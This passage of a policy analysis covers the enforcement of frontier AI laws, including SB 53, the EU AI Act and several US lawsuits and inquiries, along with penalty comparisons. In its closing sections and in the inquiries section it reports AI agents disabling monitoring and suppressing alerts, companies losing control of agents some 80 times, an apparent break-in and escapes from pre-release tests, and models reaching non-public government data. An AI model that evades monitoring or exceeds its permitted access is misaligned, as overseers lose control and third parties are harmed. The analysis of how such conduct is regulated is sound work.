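Four advocacy groups sued under the same law four days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they must show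 that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

An earlier dispute came closer to testing SB 53. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As a precaution, the company treated it as High for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, which it had not done for any earlier release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend), and that OpenAI had released the model without them. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53.

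OpenAI disputed this and told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding has become public.

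Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly. SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks. If courts accept any reasonable interpretation by the company, a vague framework will carry less legal risk for it than a precise one. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by adding a sentence that directs courts to interpret ambiguities against the developer.

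### Which inquiries use the tiers

Other authorities began inquiries after the summer's incidents. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month. Australia's government sought answers after OpenAI's models reached non-public data on government websites.

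| Action | Legal basis | Does it use duties that depend on a tier? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office's requests for information | AI Act | Yes, for the questions on systemic risk |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | No |
| Advocacy groups' lawsuit | Unfair competition | No |
| FTC inquiry | General powers over business practices | No |
| Senate inquiry | Congress's power to investigate | No |
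| Australian response | General law and the company's cooperation | No |

Only the EU's action depends on a tier. Officials could act against OpenAI under general law, but that does not make the frontier laws unnecessary, because general law mostly applies after something has gone wrong. California's complaint is partly about how little the state could learn by subpoena. A reporting duty covering the 80 incidents would have given officials, months earlier, much of the information they sought.

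### New York, Illinois and the federal challenge

The New York and Illinois laws have no enforcement record because neither takes effect until January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year after that. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register in New York from November. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose risks and leaves the public to judge them. But securities regulators also have large staffs who check whether the disclosures are true.

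Federal officials have tried several ways to override state AI laws:

- In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
- The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into state AI laws in September 2025. Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).
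- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.
- The FRONTIER Act would override some state duties if Congress passed it.

The midterm elections probably made a broad override less likely. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres.

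A private lawsuit may now be the greater threat. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, argues that California's separate law on training-data summaries violates its First Amendment right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeal ruling could have wider effects even if the company loses. A court could, for example, uphold the training-data law but set a demanding test for any rule that forces companies to publish information. Other developers could then use that test to challenge SB 53's requirement to publish transparency reports. Confidential reports to officials might be easier to defend, which would push American law towards the EU's approach, where developers report a lot to regulators but publish very little.

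### What the penalties amount to

SB 53 caps penalties at one million dollars per violation regardless of the company's size, while the EU's cap grows with revenue. The table treats dollars and euros as equal for simplicity.

| Company's yearly revenue | California: cap per violation | Share of revenue | EU: cap | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | None, because the penalty applies only to large developers | 0% | 15 million | 75% |
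| Just over 500 million | 1 million | 0.2% | 15 million | 3% |
| 40 billion | 1 million | 0.0025% | 1.2 billion | 3% |

California's maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation, which a company with 40 billion dollars in annual revenue takes in about every 13 minutes. The state would have to prove 1,200 separate violations at that maximum to match the EU's cap for the same company. New York and Illinois allow three million dollars for repeated violations, which hardly changes the comparison.

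In the American states, larger companies have heavier duties but face penalties that are a smaller share of their revenue. In the EU, by contrast, the alternative cap of 15 million euros could ruin a small developer, which would have to rely on the Commission to set a proportionate fine well below it.

SB 53's cap on fines matters most when safety work is expensive. Suppose a proper outside evaluation would cost a company $5 million, counting the delay to its release. If the company expects a single $1 million fine, skipping the evaluation saves it $4 million, even if the state is certain to catch it. Bad publicity, the risk of a lawsuit, or the way courts count violations may still deter it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a test omitted for six months is one violation or one for each day.

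The penalty in the lawsuit against OpenAI could depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Bonta seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be at most 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than one maximum fine under SB 53. But California courts can also count misleading statements by how often a company made them. In 2022, an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each misleading communication about a medical device separately.

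### Reading a record without fines

Some enforcement never becomes public. The AI Office may persuade a company to improve its tests during a private dialogue, and the public would see only a slightly better product. In California, the Attorney General's office doesn't comment on possible investigations, and incident reports are confidential. The Associated Press notes one possible case, OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That behavior resembles what SB 53's clause on deceiving the developer covers, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state or what the state did.

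Among the frontier laws, the record so far includes a case in which officials saw no breach and several rules that nobody has yet tested, but no clear example of an authority that knew of a breach and did nothing:

| Matter | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's failure to file an SB 53 report on the break-in, if it filed none | No breach, in the state's view of 10 August, before METR published its findings |
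| GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's framework | Not yet tested in public; a confidential investigation is possible |
| Whether the AI Act covers escapes from pre-release tests | Not yet tested |
| EU duties for models released before August 2025 | Not yet enforceable |
| New York and Illinois duties | Not yet in force |
| Basic transparency reports by smaller frontier developers in California | In force, but without a fine for failing to publish |

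State auditors found possible breaches of New York City's hiring law that the enforcing authority had missed. An outside auditor would need access to the confidential files to do the same for the frontier laws, and nobody has published such an audit.

California's first yearly summary of incident reports should help to tell these cases apart. If it lists no incidents for 2026, even though one company admitted that year to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, the definition of a reportable incident is probably too narrow. If it lists several, officials knew more than the public did, and the next question is how they responded.
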